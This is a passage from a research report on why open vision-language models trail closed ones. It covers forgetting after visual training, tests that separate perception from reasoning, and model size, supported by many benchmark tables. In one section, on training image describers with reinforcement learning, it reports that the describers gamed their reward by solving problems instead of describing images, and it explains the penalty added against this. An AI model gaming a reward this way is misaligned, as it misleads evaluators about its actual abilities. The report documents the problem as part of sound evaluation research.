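| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo 3 | 0.0 | – | −42.7 | −10.6 |

Knowledge held up far better than it had in Qwen1.5, but the four models not built on Qwen3 lost a lot on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, where the model writes out its reasoning and a program then looks for the final answer. Choi and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to weaker control over the form of the output, though the scores alone cannot rule out worse reasoning. Coding results give their view some support, since InternVL3 gained 21 points and Qwen2.5-VL gained 14 on a test that runs the programs a model writes.

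The text-only models may not be the exact versions the developers started from, so other training could explain some of the differences. To check whether any further training would do the same damage, Choi and colleagues looked at a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained further on long texts. It gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. This suggests that images, or the data that comes with them, are a more likely cause than extra training in general.

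Choi and colleagues trace the losses to the "attention sink", an early token that receives much of a model's attention whatever the text is about. If a is the share of attention that one part of the model gives to its sink, they define the sink's strength as

$$S = \text{median} \, \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The typical share of attention going to the sink is about 91 percent in Qwen3-8B (S = 2.36), 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B (S = 1.18) and 56 percent in Olmo 3 (S = 0.24). Models with weaker sinks before visual training lost more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for instruction following across the six pairs and 0.88 across a larger set of 17.

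This could help developers choose a backbone, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of forgetting. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in many other ways, and 13 of the 17 pairs come from the Qwen family. Choi and colleagues tracked a smaller training run step by step. Most of the loss in instruction following came in the first 1,000 steps, before the sink weakened, and the instruction-following score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening.

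Alibaba's own reports are more favorable. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Choi and colleagues found mixed results for the 8-billion-parameter version, which gained on three of nine text tests and lost on six, mostly by small amounts.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports that its model for text, images, audio and video performs on par with text-only models of the same size. The model's instruction-tuned version scored 2.7 points lower than its text-only counterpart on a corrected version of MMLU and 0.8 points lower on GPQA.

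The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar claim. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored below Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 10 of 12 text tests, and its average across all 12 was 1.2 points lower. The report calls Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct a text-only counterpart, but other Qwen3.5 models accept images. If this one does too, the comparison measures the loss from adding audio and speech rather than images.

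### Training without visual instructions

If visual instructions cause forgetting, a model might do better without them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* with a method called ViFT. They joined an image encoder to Qwen2.5-7B and trained the model on captions to teach it to interpret images, and on text instructions to maintain its problem-solving ability. The training data included no problems about images.

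The trained model did not combine the two abilities well, so ViFT combines them when the model answers. It runs the model once on the question q with the image v, and once on the question alone. Each run produces hidden states, the vectors that the backbone computes for every token. ViFT then replaces the hidden states of the question's tokens with a weighted sum:

$$h'(v,q) = \alpha \, h(v,q) + \beta \, h(q)$$

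For reasoning tasks, ViFT sets α to 1 and β to 0.1 and changes only the upper half of the layers. In the museum example, the run without the chart contains no bar heights, but its hidden states still reflect a request to compare percentages. The MathVista score fell from 49.2 to 46.1 without this step, and to 43.9 without the text instructions in training.

The researchers also trained a version, ViFT-A, whose training included some simple questions about images. The table compares both versions with LLaVA-OneVision-7B on three visual math tests.

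| Test | ViFT | ViFT-A | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 49.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| MathVerse | 34.8 | 35.4 | 31.0 |
| MathVision | 24.0 | 20.5 | 18.1 |

ViFT's lead on MathVerse and MathVision may come from its backbone, which is newer than the Qwen2 used in LLaVA-OneVision. The answers in its text instructions also came from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, so ViFT may have learned new skills from them as well as keeping old ones. Comparing ViFT with ViFT-A avoids both problems. The simple image questions raised the score on MathVista by 6.2 points but lowered it by 3.5 on MathVision, the hardest of the three tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that short answers in the added data conflicted with the backbone's way of reasoning.

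Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, kept the instruction-tuning stage but used only text in it. They first used captions to align a Llama 2 backbone with an image encoder, then compared several mixtures of text and image instructions, each with 80,000 examples from the same collection. Two mixtures copied the proportions used for LLaVA and for Cambrian-1, another open model.

| Training | Share of text-only instructions | Average on four text tests | Average on four image tests |
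|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | – | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA's proportions | 6% | 70.1 | 54.9 |
| Cambrian-1's proportions | 25% | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| Text only | 100% | 74.4 | 49.5 |
| Mostly text | About 87.5% | 74.3 | 56.2 |

Training on text instructions, with no images in that stage, raised the average image score by almost 13 points. Replacing about an eighth of the text with image examples then closed the remaining gap to the best mixture. Even LLaVA's proportions of text and image data greatly improved the model's text scores, so the results do not show forgetting in the strict sense.

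Results also varied widely across the benchmarks in the image average. The text-only mixture beat LLaVA's by 4.2 points on AI2D, where models can often answer without looking at the diagram, but lost by 10.8 points on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Text instructions can thus teach a model how to do a task, but they are a poor substitute for training on images.

### How the remedies compare

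Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting completely, but it may be one reason why BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP did poorly on InfiMM-Eval. Training only part of the model is a compromise. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision five new tasks in sequence and found little or no forgetting when it changed only the attention layers' projection weights. Abilities that seemed lost after one task could return after training on another, perhaps because the model had merely become biased toward one form of answer. These results come from tasks with images, so text abilities might behave differently.

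Mixing in text data has the best practical record of any remedy. After first training only the connector, Alibaba trained all of Qwen3-VL on about two trillion tokens of mixed text and image data, and raised the share of text in the second trillion. It also reweighted the examples to balance text and images. These steps may explain why Qwen3-VL-8B lost little of its language ability, but its Qwen3 backbone may also be harder to damage. The drawback is that text takes up training that could have gone to images.

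Using separate parameters for images, as WINGS does, requires less extra training text but makes the model more complicated. It also protected some abilities better than others. Ordinary training lowered the scores of the same encoder and backbone on both MMLU and GSM8K. WINGS recovered almost all of the loss on MMLU but less than one point of the 5.4-point loss on GSM8K.

Merging the visually trained weights with the original ones, by averaging or another method, would take less compute because it happens after training. Choi and colleagues tried seven merging settings on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. None restored Qwen2.5-VL's instruction following, and all but the two mildest did substantial further damage.

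Google trained Gemini on images and text together from the start, which avoids damaging a finished language model. Text and images may still compete for the model's capacity, so joint training does not guarantee better text ability. A fair test would train two models on the same text, one with images and one without, but Google has released no text-only version of Gemini for such a comparison.

Some visual training has little effect on text-only performance. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) trained a model to rely more on images when they contain relevant evidence, and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed by less than 0.2 points.

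### Do closed models forget less?

The best available comparison for a closed model is indirect. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4V on text. GPT-4V scored 4.2 points lower on MMLU and 3.2 lower on GSM8K, but higher on four of the nine tests, with a large gain on coding. OpenAI has not said whether the two models had the same weights before visual training, so the differences may have other causes. The results also don't show that GPT-4V avoided forgetting altogether.

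LLaVA-1.5 scored 28 points below GPT-4V on MMLU, but visual training had lowered its language model's score on that test by only about 0.1 points. Nearly all of the difference in knowledge existed before visual training.

Forgetting may have mattered more for the open models of early 2025. InternVL3-8B lost 12.5 points on GSM8K. A larger InternVL3 model was the best open model on a general leaderboard that September, and if it lost as much, forgetting could explain part of its deficit on multi-step problems.

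Any weakening of the language model from training on images is a poor explanation for the gap in expert knowledge, which is the closed models' most consistent advantage in 2026. Of the six open models Choi and colleagues tested, none lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU or 7.4 on MMLU-Pro, and the two built on Qwen3 gained on MMLU. The tests did not include newer open models such as Qwen3.6.

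## Do open models fail at seeing or at reasoning?

Open models fail at both seeing and reasoning, and the kind of question largely determines which weakness lowers their scores more. On mathematics and science problems, small open models improved a great deal when a stronger language model did the reasoning for them. On visual tasks that people find easy and that need little reasoning, the best open model in a November 2026 comparison trailed the best closed one by 23 points.

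### One model describes, another answers

A wrong answer does not show whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) separates these steps by giving them to two models. A vision-language model describes the image in text, and a language model then answers the question using only this description. For the museum chart, a good description lists the four years and their visitor numbers, which leaves only arithmetic for the language model.

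If A(V, L) is the accuracy when model V writes the description and model L answers, then the difference

$$A(V_1, L) - A(V_2, L)$$

compares the perception of two vision-language models, because the same model reasons for both. Keeping V and changing L shows whether better reasoning would raise the score.

Qiao and colleagues used MMStar, whose questions require the image, and GPT-3.5 as the fixed reasoner. For each question, GPT-3.5 first listed what the image description should cover, such as the heights of the bars. If it later gave no answer because the description lacked the necessary facts, they counted it as a perception failure.

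| Model | Answers alone | Describes, and GPT-3.5 answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 61.6 | 54.5 | −7.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 57.1 | 48.3 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4V (closed) | 49.7 | 47.9 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B backbone | 51.6 | 44.0 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | +3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.1 | 38.1 | +5.0 |

GPT-4o wrote the most useful descriptions. The open model InternVL-Chat-v1.5 was practically level with GPT-4V, with a difference of 0.4 points, or six questions out of 1,500. InternVL-Chat-v1.5 trailed GPT-4o by 6.2 points overall, by 1.6 on the general content of pictures and by 9.2 on fine detail.

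GPT-4o led LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.5 points when each model answered alone, and by 16.4 points when GPT-3.5 answered from each model's descriptions. More than half of the lead remained with the same reasoner, so LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions must have been much worse.

The small open models still did better with GPT-3.5 than alone, especially on questions that need reasoning. Qiao and colleagues conclude that these models' small backbones limited their performance. LLaVA-1.5-7B could express facts that its own 7-billion-parameter backbone could not use well.

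GPT-3.5 also helped by specifying what the models should look for. With only a general request to describe the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.3, barely above the 33.1 it scored alone, so most of its five-point gain depended on the more specific request. But a general description leaves out more of the relevant facts, which may have hidden some of the benefit of better reasoning.

On MMStar, GPT-4o scored 61.6 percent when it answered from the images and 61 percent when it answered from its own descriptions of them. When GPT-3.5 answered from GPT-4o's descriptions instead, the score fell to 54.5 percent. Most of that drop came from GPT-3.5's weaker reasoning, because describing the images in words barely lowered GPT-4o's overall score. Gains on some questions could still have offset losses on others.

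Qiao and colleagues also kept the descriptions and changed the reasoner. For this comparison they replaced missing answers with random guesses, which slightly raised the GPT-3.5 scores.

| Model that answers | GPT-4o's descriptions | GPT-4V's | LLaVA-NeXT 34B's | LLaVA-1.5-7B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.7 | 48.5 | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.9 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
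| DeepSeek-V2 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 35.0 |

A better reasoner helped only when the description was good enough. Llama 3 70B scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-3.5 when both used GPT-4o's descriptions, but no higher when both used LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Perception therefore limited LLaVA-1.5-7B's score once it was paired with a reasoner as good as GPT-3.5. Llama 3 is an open model, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four sets of descriptions. Good open reasoners therefore existed in 2024, but the small vision-language models did not include them.

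The method's main limit is that text cannot convey everything in an image. A sentence can give the heights of four bars, but not the path of a tangled line or the outline of a puzzle piece. Qiao and colleagues also capped descriptions at 512 tokens. On questions that depend on such details, a model may extract the visual information it needs and still fail the two-stage test.

Scores on the test also depend on clear writing and instruction following. When asked about a man's hair, LLaVA-NeXT with a 7-billion-parameter backbone described a coach's clothes, while the version with a 34-billion-parameter backbone described the hair. The smaller model may have seen the hair but failed to follow the instruction.

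### Shrinking the backbone one stage at a time

Qiao and colleagues inferred from their results that perception needs only a small language model. To show this, they trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to describe images. It scored 43.3 on MMStar when GPT-3.5 answered the questions from its descriptions, close to the 44 of LLaVA-NeXT with its 34-billion-parameter backbone.

*Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) disputes this. The models in *Prism* differed in encoder, training data and much else, so Endo and Yeung-Levy built models that differed only in the backbone. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 8 billion down to 0.6 billion parameters, with the same encoder design and training examples.

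When these models answered alone, using the smallest backbone lowered scores most on visual tasks, by 48 percent for locating objects and 38 percent for judging which pictures look alike. Scores fell much less on science questions, where knowledge stored in the backbone matters more.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then ran the two-stage test and shrank the language model in one stage at a time. Qwen3-8B wrote in advance all the instructions about what to look for, so a small model's poor instructions could not affect the result. Shrinking only the describer's language model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 points on MMStar. Shrinking only the reasoner, which answers the question, lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Even on MMStar's reasoning questions, shrinking the describer often lowered accuracy at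 least as much as shrinking the reasoner.

Training may explain much of the disagreement. The small describer in *Prism* learned from image descriptions and text instructions, whereas Endo and Yeung-Levy's models had to learn many different visual tasks. The two researchers suspect that a small backbone cannot learn so many separate ways of extracting information. Further training on 950,000 image captions reduced the small describers' disadvantage, which supports this explanation.

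These results also show that perception depends partly on the backbone, which must find the relevant information in the encoder's vectors. A small backbone does this worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model may also be bad at writing down what it has found, and the two-stage test cannot distinguish this from bad perception. The experiment included only small, open models, so it does not measure how much backbone size contributes to the gap with closed models.

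### Giving open models a better reasoner

By 2025, developers could use much stronger language models for the second stage. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired open Qwen2.5-VL models with Qwen3-8B, an open language model that reasons at length. The vision-language model describes the image with the question in mind and attempts a solution. Qwen3-8B reads both the description and the attempt, then gives the final answer.

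They also trained the describers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. A description earned a reward if the reasoner reached the right answer from it. The describers then started to solve the problems themselves instead of describing the images. Gou and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty λ when an output led to the right answer but contained no description:

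$$R = \mathbb{1}(\text{right answer}) - \lambda \, \mathbb{1}(\text{right answer and no description})$$

Two-stage tests in general are vulnerable to this kind of cheating, because a model that includes the answer in its description will appear to have better perception than it does.

The table gives results for two of the seven tests and the average of all seven, most of which involve mathematics.

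| Model | MathVision | MMMU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.9 | 50.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Qwen3-8B | 40.8 | 60.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 64.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.8 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B with Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 67.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 31.2 | 70.7 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 43.6 | 72.6 | 53.7 |
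| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 41.9 | 75.0 | 53.9 |

With the outside reasoner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 5.9 points below GPT-4o to 5.3 points above it, and came within a point of the other two closed models. Adding Qwen3-8B without extra training produced about 7 of the 11 points gained. Weak reasoning thus accounted for much of the gap between small open models and the closed models of early 2025 on these tests. The comparison somewhat favors the open models, because the closed ones had no outside help.

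The models still differed in perception. The 32-billion-parameter model led the 3-billion-parameter one by 17.6 points when each answered alone and by 6.7 points when Qwen3-8B answered for both. Some of that 6.7-point lead may come from the larger model's better attempts at a solution, so it does not measure perception alone.

The better reasoner also helped less on questions that require expert knowledge. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 17.9 points on MathVision but by only 7.4 on MMMU, where the model stayed 10.3 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's MMMU score fell slightly, perhaps because Qwen3-8B has less knowledge than the larger backbone that had previously done the reasoning.

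### Evidence that a model reads but does not use

Some failures may occur between seeing and reasoning. A model could encode the evidence correctly and still reason from it less well than from the same evidence in text. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, tested this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in text. They turned each problem into a picture of its own words. Each model then solved the problems from the original text, from the picture, and from its own transcription of the picture. The loss from switching to pictures has two parts:

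$$\text{text} - \text{picture} = (\text{text} - \text{transcription}) + (\text{transcription} - \text{picture})$$

The first part is the cost of misreading. Lau and colleagues attribute the second to a "reasoning-access gap", meaning that the model has read the problem but does not apply its full reasoning ability to it. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5 on the text, 76.4 on its transcriptions and 70.9 on the pictures:

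$$4.6 = -0.9 + 5.5$$

Misreading did not lower Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score, but the model still did worse with pictures. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 11 points with pictures, and using its transcriptions did not lower its overall score either.

Lau and colleagues also report that when Qwen3-VL-8B got a problem wrong from a picture, it had transcribed the problem correctly in 92 percent of cases (133 of 144). The model also got about 122 of the 500 problems wrong as plain text, only about 22 fewer than as pictures, so most of those 133 errors were probably ordinary failures in mathematics.

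The effect may be larger in open models than in closed ones. Lau and colleagues gave three newer models the difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond both as text and as images.

| Model | Text | Pictures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 66.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash led Qwen3.6-27B by 8.1 points on text and by 12.2 on pictures, so the switch to pictures accounts for about a third of its lead on pictures. The switch accounts for half of its lead over Gemma 4 31B. Some of this effect may come from misreading, since science questions often contain formulas that are hard to transcribe. Results from one closed model also can't establish a general difference between open and closed models.

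Their training method, TIGER, is designed to close the reasoning-access gap. It collects problems that a model solves as text but fails as pictures, then trains the model on the pictures with a reward for right answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over six tests rose from 60.0 to 66.3. Training on the same problems as text raised it only to 62.9, so just over half of the improvement depended on using pictures. The training pictures contained only printed text, but the method also helped on MathVerse, which has real geometric diagrams. The score there rose from 54.5 to 65.8.

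In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in ordinary images that models failed to use. To check whether a model had seen the relevant objects, they asked it to draw a box around each one. To check its reasoning, they replaced the image with a correct description. One test asks for counts in edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 4 percent of these questions correctly from the pictures, but answered all of them correctly from descriptions that stated the count.

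On 27 percent of the questions about edited pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes but gave the wrong number as its answer, usually the number that would be correct for a normal animal or object. On 69 percent, it got both the boxes and the answer wrong. So although the model often failed to use the evidence, it more often failed to see it.

Ding and colleagues also tried two remedies: a more detailed image, and step-by-step reasoning with a vote over five answers. On questions about small objects in large photographs, the more detailed image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 59 to 83 percent, while reasoning did not help. On MathVerse, the more detailed image added 2 points and reasoning added 18. The model was therefore limited by perception on the photograph questions and by reasoning on MathVerse.

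The boxes are an imperfect test of whether a model saw an object. The other model in the study, InternVL3.5-8B, drew correct boxes for fewer than 1 percent of the questions about small objects but answered 53 percent of them correctly. Without the image it answered 35 percent correctly, so it must have seen some objects that it could not box.

### Visual tasks that people find easy

A more direct way to compare perception is to give open and closed models questions that require almost no reasoning or special knowledge. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,876 such questions, with tasks such as following a line through crossings, reading distorted letters or finding the odd shape in a grid. The team accepted a question only if three people answered it correctly, then removed questions that models found easy. A model gets credit for a question if at least one of three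 attempts is right.

GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored highest of the eight models tested, with 65.6 percent. Kimi K2.6, the best of the three open models, scored 42.2 percent.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K2.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 83.4 | 32.6 | 50.8 |
| Shapes and charts | 82.5 | 44.2 | 38.3 |
| Following lines and contours | 66.9 | 32.2 | 34.7 |
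| Recognizing objects, colors and actions | 66.7 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Spatial relations | 65.1 | 44.8 | 20.3 |
| Finding and counting objects | 31.7 | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Reading text | 58.0 | 47.0 | 11.0 |
| All questions | 65.6 | 42.2 | 23.4 |

This is strong evidence that open models still trail the best closed ones in perception. As in the 2024 results from *Prism*, the gap is especially large for fine detail. But closed models also vary widely, and not all of them beat every open model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2, below Kimi K2.6. The other two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6V, scored 32.4 and 24.0.

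Many failures occurred in both open and closed models. A comic in the test has a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra, two other closed models and Kimi K2.6 all read it as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on every attempt. Su and colleagues warn that a wrong answer does not prove that a model misperceived the image, since it can also misunderstand the question or reason badly. Here, the models may have encoded the letters correctly and then replaced them with a more likely word.

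Closed models can also do very badly at visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 problems, such as counting the regions in a drawing. The best, GPT-5.5, solved nine (11 percent), while three people averaged 96 percent.

### Why two error counts disagree

Researchers who sort models' errors by cause have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Yuan and colleagues attributed 41.5 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on MMGist to reasoning, 22.8 percent to perception, 17.9 percent to missing knowledge, 10.3 percent to misunderstanding and 7.5 percent to calculation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 closed models, attributed 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception.

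These percentages are shares of wrong answers, and the two error rates are very different. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 32 percent of its MMGist answers wrong, while the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* together got 9.4 percent wrong. Multiplying each share by its error rate gives the number of errors of that type per 100 answers.

| Errors per 100 answers | MMGist (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | *Humanity's First Exam* (18 models) |
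|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| All other causes | 24.7 | 2.5 |
| Total | 32.0 | 9.4 |

Perception errors were about equally frequent in the two tests, but other errors were ten times as frequent on MMGist. The close match for perception is partly a coincidence, because 42 percent of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* have no image and the tests covered different models.

The choice of questions explains why the other errors differ so much. MMGist draws on college exams, medical questions and logic puzzles, which give a model many chances to fail through bad reasoning or missing knowledge. Kelly and colleagues wanted *Humanity's First Exam* to contain simple tasks on which a failure would look absurd. At least three of four people had to solve the original version of each task without a calculator or a web search, which excluded most questions that need expert knowledge or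 long calculations. Each prompt also had to cause at least one error in a panel of closed models, as visual tasks that are easy for people often do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both benchmarks, so its results show how the choice of questions affects a single model. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts into sets of four similar ones, and its strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 percent on sets about mathematics and symbols but only 21.1 percent on sets about vision. Reasoning was the largest single cause of its errors on MMGist, but it did worst on vision in *Humanity's First Exam*. It was also on the panel that helped select the prompts for that exam, which probably lowered both scores.

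The split between perception and reasoning also depends on how errors are labeled. Kelly and colleagues assigned 73 percent of errors to perception, including 31 points for errors about a position, direction or path in an image and 23 points for counting errors. Another researcher could reasonably call some of these reasoning errors, since following a path or counting objects takes several steps. If all of them were counted as reasoning errors, perception's share would fall to 19 percent, slightly below its share on MMGist.

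Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of one wrong answer for each combination of model and prompt. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84 percent of cases and classified 72 percent of the errors as perception errors. This agreement shows that the two models applied the categories similarly, but not that the categories correctly separate seeing from reasoning. An error can also have two causes, as when a model misreads one bar and then compares the wrong numbers, but a single label records only one.

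Neither count covers open models, because all 29 models that Kelly and colleagues tested are closed, and Yuan and colleagues classified only Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors. On MMGist, the best open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, got about 45% of answers wrong, 13 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The causes of those extra errors are unknown, but weak reasoning alone is unlikely to explain them, because the open model trailed by more on visual perception than on visual logic.

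## How much do size and the language backbone explain?

Size probably explains part of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much because most owners of closed models keep the sizes secret. Larger models usually score higher within an open family, but size predicts scores poorly across families. On MMGist, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scored 42.0, while InternVL3.5 with 38 billion scored 39.8, so the quality of the backbone and the training must also matter a great deal.

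### Three differences in 2024

In *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) named three differences between open and closed models. They built an open model, InternVL 1.5, to reduce all three.

| Difference | Closed models | Typical open models | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually 100 billion parameters or more | Encoder of 0.3 billion, backbone of 7 or 13 billion | Encoder of 6 billion, backbone of 20 billion |
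| Image resolution | Adapts to the image | Fixed, for example at 336 by 336 pixels | Up to 40 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, plus a shrunken copy of the whole image |
| Languages | Many | Mostly English | English and Chinese |

The figure of 100 billion can only be an estimate for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, because their sizes are secret. Chen and colleagues list sizes for only two closed models, and size does not appear to have been decisive for either. Apple's MM1, with 30 billion parameters, scored 44.7 on MMMU, and StepFun's Step-1V, with 100 billion, scored 49.9. Two open models scored higher than both. LLaVA-NeXT, with 35 billion parameters, scored 51.1, and InternVL 1.2, with 40 billion, scored 51.6.

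InternVL 1.5 was smaller than InternVL 1.2 because its language backbone had 20 billion parameters instead of 34 billion. Its developers also trained the encoder further and added the tiles and the Chinese data.

| Test | InternVL 1.2 (40 billion) | InternVL 1.5 (26 billion) | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 57.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 68.0 | 83.8 | 78.5 |
| MathVista | 47.7 | 53.5 | 49.9 |
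| MMMU | 51.6 | 45.2 | 56.8 |

The new model overtook GPT-4V on three of these tests but fell further behind on MMMU. Chen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the smaller backbone. That is plausible, since MMMU requires a lot of knowledge, but the two backbones also came from different developers, as well as differing in size. Resolution is unlikely to explain the remaining gap on MMMU, because in the team's experiments, using more tiles improved text and document reading but slightly lowered MMMU scores.

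A larger encoder did little to raise MMMU scores either. InternVL 1.2 and LLaVA-NeXT both have backbones of 34 billion parameters, but InternVL led by only half a point with an encoder 20 times as large. Chen and colleagues set aside the tests on which resolution mattered most, and InternVL did better on 9 of the remaining 11. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models also differed in training data and resolution.

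In their January 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues also inferred that Qwen-VL-Chat led other open models on hard questions because it had a stronger language backbone. This is weak evidence, because Qwen-VL also had far more training data than models such as LLaVA-1.5.

### Open and closed models from one company

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 55.2 on MMGist, and its closed Qwen3.6-Plus scored 61.0. Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 49.3, and its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.8. The table shows the gap in each pair.

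| Type of task | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 11.3 | 25.2 |
| Science and mathematics | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| Medicine | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| Visual perception | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| Visual logic | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Diagrams and reading text | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Spatial understanding | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 17.5 |

Half of the 11.6-point gap between the best open and closed models on MMGist lies between two models that Alibaba built, so a lack of know-how among open developers can't explain that half.

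In both pairs, the closed model leads most on expert knowledge and least on spatial tasks. Greater size would produce this pattern, since a larger model can store more facts, but so would training on more text. Yuan and colleagues report neither the size of Qwen3.6-Plus nor how Alibaba trained it, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

### Larger models in the same family

Open model families come in several published sizes, which makes it easier to see what size contributes. *LENS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such families on photographs from social media, more than half of them posted after January 2025. It included two reasoning tasks, one on how objects relate in space and one that requires knowledge from outside the picture.

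| Model | Parameters (billions) | Spatial relations | Scene knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| | 7 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| | 32 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| | 72 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| InternVL3 | 2 | 40.6 | 48.6 |
| | 9 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| | 38 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| | 78 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | Secret | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Secret | 56.2 | 59.3 |

Every increase in size raised both scores. The largest Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o on spatial relations and nearly matched it on scene knowledge, so comparing GPT-4o with only the small versions would have greatly overstated the gap. Size made little difference to counting, though. Qwen2.5-VL counted objects correctly 58.8 percent of the time with 3 billion parameters and 59.8 percent with 72 billion.

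MMGist gives a less regular picture.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 25.1 (2 billion) | 49.3 (31 billion) | 24.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 32.5 (4 billion) | 39.8 (38 billion) | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.0 (4 billion) | 47.3 (27 billion) | 5.3 |
| Ovis2 | 31.3 (8 billion) | 32.4 (16 billion) | 1.1 |

Qwen3.5's small gain is partly misleading because the largest version did unusually badly on diagrams, possibly because its answers were unreadable. Going from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised the family's scores by 9.0 points on expert knowledge and 9.5 on science and mathematics.

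Newer models can also outscore much larger, older ones. On the Olympiad problems of *OMIBench*, InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters scored 26.3, while the older InternVL3 with 78 billion scored 23.8. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL scored 35.8 and its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8. The newer models have newer backbones, but their developers also changed the visual training, so the backbone may not explain all of the improvement.

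No open model tested on MMGist had more than 38 billion parameters. The nine small open models averaged 32.4, 11.2 points below the eight larger ones. That difference is bigger than the 8.5-point gap between the larger open models and the closed ones. If the closed models are much larger still, size could explain a good part of the 8.5-point gap.

The closed companies' cheaper models fit this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini averaged 45.3, only 1.7 points above the larger open models. Most of the closed models' lead comes from the flagships, which are presumably larger, though the companies may also have spent more on training them.

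### Total and active parameters

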